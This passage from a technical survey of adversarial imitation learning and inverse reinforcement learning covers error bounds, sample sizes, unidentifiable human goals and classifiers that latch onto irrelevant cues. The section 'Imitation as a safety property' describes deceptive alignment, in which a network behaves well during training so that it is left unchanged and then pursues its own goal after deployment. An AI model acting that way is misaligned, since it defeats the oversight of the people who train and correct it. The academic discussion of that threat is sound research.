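shortfall ≤ (compatible coefficient / (1 − γ)) × (approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error).

The approximation error is the smallest advantage that any policy in the trainer's class achieves on the data. The optimisation error is the difference between that minimum and the advantage training achieved, and the estimation error comes from the limited number of samples. A larger set of tests can reduce the compatible coefficient but not increase it, since it offers more ways to build the utility.

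The weights also matter when some outcomes are far worse than others. If the loss from a disastrous reply is 1,000 times the difference in utility between a good reply and a useless one, the utility must be scaled down by a factor of about 1,000 to fit between 0 and 1, and the bound on the original scale is about 1,000ε. An advantage of 0.001 is barely better than guessing, but it allows one extra disaster in every thousand replies.

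### What has to hold

The bound requires that the tests can express the utility, at least approximately and with moderate weights. Xu and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that can represent only constant functions. Such a classifier can't distinguish any two policies, so ε is always zero, and the shortfall can be as large as the task allows. Real classifiers fail less obviously when the utility depends on something they can't detect.

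The policy search also has to succeed, because the bound is useful only when ε is small. An ε of zero is possible if the policy can do everything the demonstrator does, but may not be otherwise. The classifier search matters just as much, because ε is defined as the largest advantage of any test in F, while the trainer measures only the advantage of the classifier that training produced. If that classifier is poor, the measured advantage may be close to zero even for a policy that a better classifier of the same size would easily distinguish from the demonstrator.

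Nor does the trainer know the true averages, since there are only so many demonstrations. For m independent demonstrations and a finite number |F| of tests, a standard argument (Hoeffding's inequality applied to every test) shows that, with probability at least 1 − η, every measured average on human actions is within

√(log(2|F|/η) / (2m))

of the true one. The trainer can sample the policy at will, so the error on its side can be as small as we like. With a million tests, 1,000 demonstrations and η at 5%, the error is about 0.09. With 100,000 demonstrations it falls to about 0.009. Extra tests are cheap by comparison: a million times as many raise the error with 1,000 demonstrations only from 0.09 to 0.13.

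Neural networks have far more possible settings than that. A classifier with a million 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2 to the power of 32 million different tests, and the formula then requires about 1.1 billion demonstrations for an error of 0.1. This count is crude because most of those tests are nearly identical or unlikely to result from training. Xu and colleagues use a finer measure, Rademacher complexity, which is how well the tests can fit random labels. Even so, with scores between −1 and 1, 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, their estimation error includes a term of 0.73 before counting the classifier's complexity. Such bounds are more useful for showing which quantities matter than for certifying a particular policy.

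A richer class of tests makes the expressibility condition easier to meet but the sample-size condition harder. A very rich class contains a test that gives every recorded demonstration 1 and almost any new action 0, so the measured advantage is close to 1 even for a policy that imitates perfectly. Training against such a test pushes the policy to reproduce the recordings. A smaller class can't memorise the recordings in this way, but it may be unable to express the utility, or need large weights to do so.

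Xu and colleagues looked for this trade-off in simulated robots. They penalised classifiers whose scores changed steeply between similar inputs, which in effect shrinks the set of tests. Moderate penalty weights of 0.1 and 1 gave better policies than no penalty or a weight of 10. According to their formula, removing layers from the classifier should also help, but it made no significant difference. The theory therefore predicted the direction of the trade-off correctly but was a poor guide to designing the network.

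The mix of situations must also be the same in training and in use. The bound is an average over the training situations, so the policy can still do much worse than the demonstrator in rare ones. Suppose 10% of the training situations are hard, and the policy falls 0.09 short of the demonstrator on these but does 0.01 better on the easy ones. Their average performance is then equal, and even a test that uses only the hard situations has an advantage of just 0.009 when averaged over all training situations. But if half of the situations in use are hard, the policy falls 0.04 short on average. The sampling method must stay the same too. Drawing ten replies and keeping the one with the highest classifier score produces a different policy, with its own ε.

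### How the bound grows with the length of a task

If the classifier scores a complete answer once, the bounds above apply directly, regardless of the answer's length. If a task has T steps, each with a utility between 0 and 1, and the advantage on single steps averages ε over the task, the total shortfall is at most εT. This bound holds because the policy's average covers the situations the policy itself reaches, so the comparison includes the consequences of its mistakes.

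*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2021) proves this bound up to a constant factor and compares it with the bounds for two other ways of imitating.

| What the trainer matches | What the trainer needs | Worst-case shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Steps the policy takes, against steps the demonstrator takes | Recordings and an environment | εT |
| Actions in situations from the recordings (copying) | Recordings | εT² |
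| Actions in situations the policy reaches, as in DAgger | An environment and an expert who answers questions | εHT |

H is an upper limit on the utility lost from one wrong action if the expert takes over afterwards. It is small when mistakes are easy to correct and as large as T when they are permanent.

An example that Swamy and colleagues call Cliff shows where the extra factor of T comes from. A wrong turn at the first step of a 100-step drive sends the car over a cliff, where it stays for the rest of the drive. Suppose the average error per step is 0.001. When a classifier is applied to the policy's own driving, every step at the bottom of the cliff counts as a difference, so this error allows a 0.1% chance of the wrong turn and an average loss of 0.1 steps. When the trainer compares actions only on the demonstrator's recordings, the wrong turn counts as one step in 100, so the same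 error allows a 10% chance of the wrong turn and an average loss of 10 steps.

But a small error can be much harder to reach when it is measured on the policy's own driving rather than on the demonstrator's recordings. The earlier driver, who had a 1% chance at each step of leaving the lane for good, spent about 37 steps out of 100 on the verge. This driver's error is 0.01 on the demonstrator's recordings, but a test for being on the verge has an advantage of 0.37. Multiplying that advantage by 100 steps gives the same loss of 37. Swamy and colleagues warn that when mistakes are permanent, keeping ε constant as the task gets longer may require the chance of error at each step to shrink in proportion to 1/T.

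Matching whole courses of behaviour gives a better bound, but it also makes the search harder, which Swamy and colleagues treat as a hidden drawback. In a task with ten possible actions at each of ten steps, where every sequence leads somewhere different, there are ten billion possible sequences. A trainer who matches actions in given situations faces only ten choices at each step, or 100 in all.

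Xu and colleagues reach the same conclusion for tasks with a discount factor γ. The effective length of such a task is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps when γ is 0.99. The bound for copying grows with the square of that length, while the bound for adversarial imitation grows in proportion to it. In their experiments with only three demonstrations per task, the copying policies fell behind as the effective length increased. They add that copying was competitive with plenty of demonstrations, and they do not conclude that adversarial imitation is better overall.

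Foster and colleagues found that copying need not get worse with length, which is compatible with these proofs. The factor of T² describes the worst policy with a given average error, and copying with the logarithmic loss doesn't usually produce that policy. The loss is summed over a recording, so a 10% chance of the wrong turn adds about 0.1 per recording, however many correct steps follow. Foster and colleagues use this to bound the error over a whole recording instead of the average error per step. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation and the policy applies one rule at every step, the shortfall is roughly R · log|Π|/n, where R is the range of the total utility, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recordings.

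That result assumes that one of the candidate policies is the demonstrator's. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study the case where none is, so the learner can only hope to do about as well as the best candidate. They prove that next-token prediction, the form that copying takes in language models, falls behind the best candidate by a factor that grows with the length of the text. For any objective of the same kind, that factor is at least proportional to the length. Other methods could in principle keep it constant, but may need far more computation.

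### A game in which the policy can beat the demonstrator

The definition of ε describes a zero-sum game in which one player picks a policy to make the advantage small and the other picks a test to make it large. Swamy and colleagues note that if the policy player can choose the demonstrator's own policy, the value of the game is zero. Christiano adds in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that it doesn't matter who moves first. Either there is a test on which no policy does as well as the human, or there is a mixture of policies that no available test can distinguish from the human. He also observes that Abbeel and Ng's method can never do better than the expert and copies every quirk that its features can measure.

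The ceiling comes from allowing every test to count in both directions. A human-or-machine classifier can use any difference as evidence, so if "fewer collisions than the demonstrator" identifies the machine, the policy loses reward for driving more safely. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed the ceiling by fixing the sign of every feature in advance. They assume that the unknown utility is a weighted sum of features that are all good to have, such as speed or staying on the road, so no weight is negative. The weights also add up to 1. Writing μ(ψ) for the policy's average features and μ_E for the demonstrator's, they look for the policy that achieves

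v* = max over policies ψ of (min over weights w of w · (μ(ψ) − μ_E)).

The value v* is the policy's lead over the demonstrator under the least favourable weights, and it is never negative. By the minimax theorem, v* is the same whichever player chooses first. If the weights are chosen first, the best policy for them is at least as good as the demonstrator. If some policy does better on every feature, v* is positive, and that policy beats the demonstrator whatever the true weights are.

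Their algorithm starts with equal weights on all features. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current weights, then reduces every feature's weight, with larger reductions for features on which that policy did well. It returns an equal mixture of the policies from all the rounds. The mixture's utility is at least the demonstrator's plus v*, minus an error that shrinks with more rounds and demonstrations. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, a much lower bound than Abbeel and Ng's when there are many features.

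Syed and Schapire tested both algorithms in a small driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

| | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's algorithm | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
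| Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's algorithm | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Their algorithm also drove at medium speed without collisions when it had no demonstrator. The improvement over the bad demonstrator therefore came mostly from the signs rather than the demonstrations. If that driver wanted to hit cars, as Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver did, the signs would be wrong and the guarantee would fail. Syed and Schapire recommend including both a feature and its negative when its direction is uncertain. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the algorithm goes back to imitating the demonstrator.

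*Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) adds information about the demonstrations instead. Someone who can judge the task, though perhaps not do it, estimates the probability that each of a small share of the recorded actions came from an optimal policy. In one of the paper's two methods, a separate model learns from these estimates to predict the missing ones. The human-or-machine classifier then gives more weight to the actions with high estimates, so the policy imitates a better version of the demonstrator. In the example of the three replies, a judge who ruled out only the mistakes would raise the utility of the target from 0.71 to 0.717. Like the signs, these judgements provide evidence about the goal that the behaviour alone doesn't.

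### How many demonstrations are enough

A trainer often doesn't need to match everything the demonstrator does. A mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in wording, and a policy needs to produce only one. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) assume that the true utility is one of a known list of candidates and make no assumption about how the demonstrator chooses among good answers.

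They show that copying can fail in this setting. Suppose every question has two possible answers, A and B. Under one candidate utility only A is correct, and under the other both are. A demonstrator who always answers A is consistent with both candidates. The natural set of policies to fit contains every policy that is always correct under at least one candidate. A maximum-likelihood policy from this set answers A on the questions in the training data but can answer B on a new one, which may be wrong, even though A is correct under both candidates.

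Their own learner keeps a weight for each candidate and gives the answer with the most total weight behind it. In the simplest case, utilities are 0 or 1 and demonstrations are always correct. After seeing a demonstration, the learner removes every candidate under which the demonstration is wrong. It doubles the weight of each candidate under which the demonstration is correct but the learner's own answer is wrong. Because the learner chose the answer with the most weight, doubling never adds more weight than removal takes away, so the total never exceeds its starting value, the number of candidates. The true candidate's weight doubles with every mistake, so after M mistakes, 2^M is at most the number of candidates. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, although nobody tells it which answers were wrong.

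In tasks with many steps, whether adversarial imitation needs fewer demonstrations than copying depends on how many utilities and how many policies are plausible. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, analyse an adversarial method that also learns a model of the environment. To come within ε of the demonstrator, it needs about σ² · log|R|/ε² demonstrations, where |R| is the number of candidate utilities and σ² is the variance of the demonstrator's total utility. For a fixed range of total utility, this number hardly depends on the length of the task. Copying needs about σ² · log|Π|/ε² demonstrations, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies, if the demonstrator's behaviour varies, but only about log|Π|/ε if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation.

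Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the adversarial method needs about 17,000 demonstrations when there are 1,000 candidate utilities and 2^100 candidate policies, the variance is 0.25 and ε is 0.01. Copying needs about 170,000 for the variable demonstrator but only 6,900 for the consistent one. Each recording of a consistent demonstrator shows exactly which action to copy, even in an unpredictable environment, whereas the adversarial method has to average out the randomness in the outcomes. Li and colleagues also prove that no imitation method can avoid the dependence on σ²/ε² in the hardest cases.

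Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, obtain a faster rate by modifying the objective to penalise both large rewards and drift from a reference policy. One term of the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N demonstrations, and another in proportion to 1/K for K practice runs. Halving the first term takes twice as many demonstrations instead of four times as many, even if the demonstrator's behaviour varies. Because this error includes the penalties, it differs from the plain shortfall in utility, so the result does not contradict the limits on ordinary imitation.

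A short list of candidate utilities does not always make imitation feasible. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove that in tasks of several steps, being able to represent the true reward for each step is not enough in general, even if the learner can ask the expert questions. The bound of εT still holds, so the difficulty must lie in finding a policy with a small ε. Being able to represent the expert's value function (the total reward to expect from an action if the expert takes over afterwards) is enough if the expert answers questions about situations the policy has reached, but not if the learner has only recordings.

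Their algorithm, OVI, learns the policy one step of the task at a time and tests it against possible value functions. It also avoids the need to keep a weight for every complete answer, a need that Viano and colleagues say makes earlier reward-based methods intractable. In simulated control tasks where the learner's network was narrower than the expert's, OVI outperformed copying, DAgger and a value-based method that used only recordings. Its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller.

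## What human behaviour leaves unsaid about the goal

If no available test can tell a policy from the demonstrator, the two perform about equally well at whatever the demonstrator was trying to do, but the trainer still doesn't know what that was. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is harmless for imitation, where an inferred reward only has to help the policy act like the person. It matters when the purpose is to find out what the person wants, for example to correct their mistakes or predict what they would do in different circumstances.

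*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes economic research on Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied little, so records of past purchases are a poor guide to what Danes would buy if it fell. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated the preferences behind the purchases, then calculated what people with those preferences would do under other taxes.

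### Many goals fit the same actions

Behaviour is ambiguous about the goal even if people are rational apart from some random noise. In an environment with ten states and three actions, a reward function consists of 30 numbers. A complete description of someone's behaviour needs only 20, because the three probabilities in each state add up to 1. Rawat and Rust note that log π(a | s), the logarithm of the person's action probabilities, is always a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. The basic version of Fu and colleagues' method learns this reward, which is reliable only in the original environment.

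Economists often supply the ten missing numbers by assuming they know the reward of one action in every state. If the assumption is wrong, the estimated reward still fits the behaviour perfectly. A safer remedy is to watch the same person in two environments. Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that this determines the reward up to a constant if the effects of actions differ enough between the two.

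### When a goal and an error cancel out

People also make systematic errors, which create an ambiguity that observing them in more environments may not remove. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose daily between working on a tedious task and relaxing. Work is worth −1 on the day and brings a benefit later. The benefit is 0.8 for Ann, who is rational, so a day's work is worth −0.2 to her. It is 2 for Ben, but he gives later benefits only 40% of the weight they deserve, so a day's work also looks worth −0.2 to him. If both work with probability σ(−0.2), each works on 45% of days. We could not tell them apart from their choices however many days we recorded, although Ann would be better off always relaxing and Ben always working.

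Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward into behaviour, errors included. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the observed behaviour. The observer in their model already knows what the person would do in every state, so further observation doesn't help. For any policy the observer then follows on the person's behalf, there is a reward that fits the evidence and under which the policy's loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

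An obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and they find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any:

- The person has no goal, and the planner is a list of what they do.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
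- The reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Every correct explanation generates the person's behaviour when run, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The absurd explanations add only a few lines to that program. A sensible explanation probably has to add much more, such as the exact strength of every bias. Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine.

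They argue this last step informally, and program length depends on the programming language. Their result about opposite goals is firmer. If we reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner seek low rewards, the behaviour stays the same and the program barely gets longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who pursues a goal well from someone who pursues the opposite goal extremely badly.

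Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as an error. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans show how one such assumption can help. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a paper and leaves it until the last day. They fitted two models to her choices. One assumed that she was rational apart from noise, and after six days of delay it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finally did the work, this model attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned almost to where it had started. The other model did better because Steinhardt and Evans had included the right bias in it, the possibility that Alice undervalued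 later rewards. It never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

### Decisions that reveal a loss

Some goals can be recovered with a fairly modest assumption about errors. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a person who makes many yes-or-no decisions, such as an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The doctor's loss is c for treating a patient who isn't having one and 1 − c for failing to treat a patient who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treatment has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and no treatment has an expected loss of q(1 − c). Treatment is better when q is greater than c, so the probability at which the doctor starts treating equals c. A doctor with a threshold of 10% regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

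To find c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

log(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how many cases fall near the threshold. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions locate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If only a tenth as many cases fall near the threshold, the number rises to about 740. If every case is clear, p_c is zero and no method works. For example, everyone would release a traveller whose perfectly accurate test for a dangerous disease came back negative, however they weigh public health against freedom of movement. A traveller with symptoms and no test result would divide them.

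The result requires the observer to know the true probability in each case and the doctor to minimise expected loss. Laidlaw and Russell relax the second condition to include doctors who ignore some of the evidence. If the observer knows that a doctor uses only blood pressure and heart rate, the same formula applies, but the threshold is on the probability calculated from those two measurements. If the observer doesn't know which evidence the doctor uses, the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the proof needs a further technical condition. Laidlaw and Russell also show that if the observer knows only that the doctor's decisions are close to optimal, c remains uncertain even with unlimited data.

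These doctors may overlook evidence, but they make the best use of what they consider. Suppose another doctor estimates every risk at twice its true value and treats patients whose estimated risk is at least 20%. The true threshold is again 10%, so an observer would conclude that this doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when the doctor actually considers it four times as bad. As with Ann and Ben, an observer can't detect the mistake from the decisions alone, but could ask the doctor for risk estimates and compare them with outcomes.

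People may also still be learning what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If we assume only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, an observer who always recommends the viewer's latest choice does almost as well as the viewer, with a total loss at most 1 larger. But with only that assumption, no method can guarantee to recover how much the viewer prefers thrillers to comedies. Measuring that preference requires stronger assumptions than copying the choices does, for instance that the viewer picks better films exponentially more often and that their estimates of the films converge on the truth.

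### How a slightly wrong model misleads

Anyone who infers goals has to assume some model of people, and Steinhardt and Evans describe three ways in which it can be wrong.

The person may have different information than the observer assumes. If somebody walks to a café that turns out to be closed, an observer who assumes people know everything relevant will conclude that this person wanted a walk.

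The observer may also be wrong about the person's options. People who don't do something because they can't may seem to have a strong preference against it. Even classifying a movement as an action can involve an assumption about motives. If an attacked pilot hits back by reflex, software that records the blow as a choice has already treated it as evidence of what the pilot values.

Long plans can also make the goal hard to infer. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions correctly. A model with the right goal can predict fewer actions correctly if it contains small errors about how the task leads to the goal. Most available records also cover many people for a short time each. Longer records tend to cover only what people do online, so they might include a student's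 reading but not the exam.

Imitation has a similar weakness if the classifier scores single steps. A policy that studies for 99 days and then skips the exam differs from the student on only 1% of steps, so the best single-step classifier has an advantage of 0.01 in telling them apart. A classifier that scores the whole 100 days can detect the missing exam every time.

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* how much damage a small modelling error can do. Suppose a traveller can reach a destination directly or through a halfway stop. Starting from any reward function for these journeys, we add 0.99x to the reward for the first leg of the indirect route and subtract x from the reward for the second. If the traveller multiplies rewards by 0.99 for each step of delay, the changes cancel, so an observer who assumes that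 discount factor can't tell the new reward function from the old one. If the traveller's real discount factor is 0.98, the new function makes the indirect route look better by 0.01x. When x is 1,000, the difference is 10, which may be enough to reverse the traveller's preference.

They prove that any error in the discount, however small, can have this effect in every environment where actions make a difference. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. The inferred reward can be about 0.5 from the true one, as far as an unrelated reward would be.

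A slight mistake about the effects of actions is just as dangerous. In a version of their example with invented numbers, someone walks on a slippery floor. An attempted step to the right is equally likely to go straight right or along either right-hand diagonal, and the other directions work the same way.

| Movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
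| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

An attempt to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards, an attempt to go left earns −1, and attempts to go in the other two directions earn 0. The walker's behaviour therefore fits both rewards equally well. But on a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left. By contrast, a mistake about how randomly the person acts is harmless, because it only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant.

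These results are worst cases, and a single contrived pair of rewards is enough to prove them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that narrowing the list of candidate rewards might avoid some of the problems. In their longer paper, they cite an empirical study by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong models can cause large errors but that better models reduce them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives a more encouraging result. It assumes that the expert's behaviour in every environment studied fits a single reward close to the true one. A reward learned from such an expert works in new environments about as well as the expert does, apart from the usual statistical error. The assumption covers somebody who slightly misunderstands the objective, but not errors that no single nearby reward can explain.

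Inferring a reward with a classifier still requires a model of how people choose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) estimates a person's behaviour separately and then calculates a reward from it. If the assumed model of choice is wrong, the calculation still gives a definite reward, but it may not be the person's own.

### What imitation avoids and what it copies

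A human-or-machine classifier used only for imitation needs no theory of human error, because it compares machine behaviour with human behaviour. The table gives the average daily utility of three policies that Ann or Ben might receive, counting later benefits at full weight.

| Policy | For Ann | For Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Never works | 0 | 0 |
| Works on 45% of days, as they do | −0.09 | 0.45 |
| Always works | −0.20 | 1.00 |

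An observer who correctly identifies the person can choose the best policy in each column, but one who mistakes Ben for Ann, or Ann for Ben, chooses a policy worse than the person's own behaviour. Imitation avoids that risk but reproduces all of Ben's procrastination, along with any harmless quirks that the classifier can detect.

Inference is therefore worthwhile when the trainer has good reason to trust the model of the person. Rawat and Rust report that Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred Google Maps travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. This is good evidence that an imperfect model can be useful, but it doesn't prove that the inferred preferences are the travellers' real ones.

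### When the demonstrator knows more than the policy

A policy trained by imitation can perform much worse than the demonstrator if the demonstrator acts on information that the policy never receives. Suppose that half of the patients whose notes mention only chest pain are having a heart attack. The doctor can see who is pale and sweating, and always makes the right decision. The policy and the classifier receive only the notes, which are the same for all of these patients. A missed heart attack counts as a loss of 9, and an unnecessary treatment counts as a loss of 1.

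The doctor treats half of these patients, so a policy that treats half of them at random produces the same notes and actions in the same proportions. No test of notes and actions can distinguish the policy from the doctor, so the distinguishing advantage is zero. But the policy misses a heart attack in a quarter of the patients and treats another quarter unnecessarily, for an average loss of 2.5, while the doctor's loss is zero. The guarantee of equal performance doesn't apply because the loss depends on the patient's condition, which none of the tests can detect.

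Treating everyone would reduce the loss to 0.5, the best possible result from the notes alone, but the classifier discourages this because the doctor sends half of the patients home. Showing the classifier each patient's eventual diagnosis would reveal the problem but not solve it, because the best test would have the same advantage of 0.5 against the random policy, a policy that treats everyone, and one that treats nobody.

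Somebody who knew the two costs would treat everyone. But the doctor was never in doubt about these patients, so by Laidlaw and Russell's result the decisions don't reveal the costs. Doctors who see only the notes would be a better source of demonstrations. The policy could match their decisions, and because they would be uncertain, their decisions could also provide evidence about the costs.

Economists routinely assume that people know things the data leave out. Rawat and Rust explain that someone who follows a fixed rule can seem to act randomly to an observer who sees only part of what that person sees. The hidden part is a passing change in taste in the standard economic model, and knowledge about the patient in the doctor's case. A policy that copies the doctor's apparent randomness loses the benefit of that knowledge.

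New situations cause a related failure. A driver recorded only on dry roads may keep to 50 km/h because of the speed limit or the stopping distance. A policy that always drives at 50 matches the recordings, but on ice the two motives would lead to different speeds. Inferring the reward from the same recordings wouldn't identify the motive either. The trainer would need recordings from icy roads or some other evidence of why the driver chose that speed.

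### Imitation as a safety property

Copying people's limits can also make a system safer. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that took control and then allowed extinction would be an extremely poor imitation and easy to distinguish from a person. They contrast imitators with systems trained to pursue long-term goals as competently as possible, for which taking control could be useful.

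Cohen and Hutter answer six objections and are most cautious about deceptive alignment, a possibility that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. For imitation, the worry is that training might produce a network containing a component with its own goal. The component would let the network imitate people well during training so that it was left unchanged, then pursue its goal after deployment. During training, the network's behaviour would look the same as an ordinary imitator's.

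They reply first that the component would need accurate beliefs about its own training and its later effects on the world, and that such beliefs don't help predict what a person will do next. Their second reply is that the network would also need another part to work out what a person would do. During training, the component's only job would be to approve that part's output. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually replace the component or put its parameters to other uses.

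Cohen and Hutter concede that the second reply is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on the network's design. For example, the two parts might share parameters, although Cohen and Hutter expect training to erode the component even then. The objection remains serious because measurements made during training can't rule out different behaviour in situations that arise only after deployment.

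Their argument is also about systems that learn by predicting human actions. A policy trained by reinforcement learning against a classifier has the same protection only while it remains hard to distinguish from people. The protection is against outcomes that no human would bring about, so a faithful imitator could still commit fraud or make fatal mistakes about as often as the people it learned from.

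## Differences the classifier wrongly uses and differences it misses

A human-or-machine classifier can tell the two apart by something unrelated to the task, such as the lighting in a recording or the formatting of an answer. The reward is then uninformative, even though the classifier looks accurate. The classifier can also miss a difference that matters, which makes a flawed policy look like a faithful imitation.

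### Why irrelevant cues are easy to learn

The classifier can lower its loss by using any feature that separates the demonstrator's actions from the policy's. Suppose a robot is learning to lift a block. People succeed in 95% of the recordings, and the policy succeeds in 80% of its attempts. The room was also slightly brighter when people made the recordings. A classifier that used only success would identify the source correctly 57.5% of the time. Its loss would be 1.33, barely below the 1.39 it would get by always answering 1/2. A classifier that used brightness could be right every time, with a loss close to zero.

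A classifier that relies on brightness gives all the policy's attempts the same low score, so the policy learns nothing from the reward. The policy can't change the brightness because it doesn't control the lights. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) suggests that this lack of control may make the problem worse in robotics than in image generation, where the generating network controls everything the classifier sees.

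They also explain why the problem grows during training. An untrained policy rarely lifts the block, so at first the classifier can use success to recognise a person. As the policy improves, success becomes less informative and the classifier has to rely more on irrelevant cues. Once the policy in the example also succeeds 95% of the time, the classifier can do better than guessing only by using brightness.

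When the classifier uses an irrelevant cue that the policy can change, such as answer length, the reward trains the policy to change it. This wastes training and can make the answers worse, as happened with length in one experiment in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*.

### Memorised block positions

Żołna and colleagues trained simulated robot arms from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations for each task. Each attempt lasted 200 steps and earned a point for every step on which the task was complete, but they used these points only to evaluate the policies. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block. A second version added two blocks that the arm could ignore.

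| Method | Red block only | With two irrelevant blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial imitation with early stopping | about 165 | about 30 |
| Żołna and colleagues' method | about 155 | about 180 |

The scores are the best averages in the first 12 hours of training. Both methods use early stopping, which ends an attempt soon after it starts to score well. This keeps successes rare in the policy's data, so success still indicates a human.

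With the extra blocks, the ordinary classifier memorised the starting block positions in all 100 demonstrations and treated any other arrangement as the policy's. Two checks support this explanation. The ordinary method did much better when Żołna and colleagues started the policy's attempts from arrangements in the demonstrations. The classifier also scored 25 new human demonstrations below 0.5, as if they came from the policy, although it scored the demonstrations it had trained on close to 1.

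Żołna and colleagues also tried a fixed reward of 1 for every human frame and 0 for every policy frame, which is what a classifier would give if an irrelevant cue perfectly separated the two. On the task with only the red block, policies trained on this reward still earned about half as many points as with their method, probably because the policy's training data included the human recordings, so it could learn which states led to reward. When extra blocks were present, the policies made no progress. Moderate success on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has learned anything about the task.

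One remedy for a classifier that relies on irrelevant cues uses the first ten frames of each attempt. Neither the person nor the policy has done anything towards the task by then, so only irrelevant cues can differ. If the classifier correctly labels at least half of these frames, the trainer reverses the training objective on them, which pushes the classifier to stop using whatever cue it relied on. Otherwise the frames have no effect. The method doesn't require a list of possible cues. It also worked when the robot's gripper had a different colour in the demonstrations, and it reached the demonstrators' level on four tasks that included stacking and insertion. Ordinary adversarial imitation without early stopping failed on all four.

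This remedy would not work for a cue that appears only after the first ten frames of an attempt. The method also depended on random changes to the brightness, cropping and rotation of the images. Without these changes, its score with the extra blocks was about 10 instead of 180.

### Successes labelled as failures

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2020) traces the problem to the labels. The usual loss labels everything the policy does as 0, including its successes. When the policy is competent, this trains the classifier to distinguish one success from another. Xu and Denil instead treat the policy's data as an unlabelled mixture in which a share η of the examples are successes, and train the classifier to separate success from failure.

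Nobody knows which attempts failed, but it is possible to estimate the classifier's loss on them. Let L₀ be the average loss from giving a set of examples the label 0. For the policy's data, L₀ is η times its value on successes plus 1 − η times its value on failures. If the policy's successes look like the demonstrations, we can use the demonstrations in their place:

(1 − η) · L₀(failures) = L₀(policy) − η · L₀(demonstrations).

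If half of the attempts succeed and the classifier scores every success 0.9 and every failure 0.1, L₀ on the policy's data is 1.20. Ordinary training would therefore penalise this classifier heavily for recognising success. Subtracting half of the demonstrations' L₀ of 2.30 leaves 0.05, the correct contribution from the failures.

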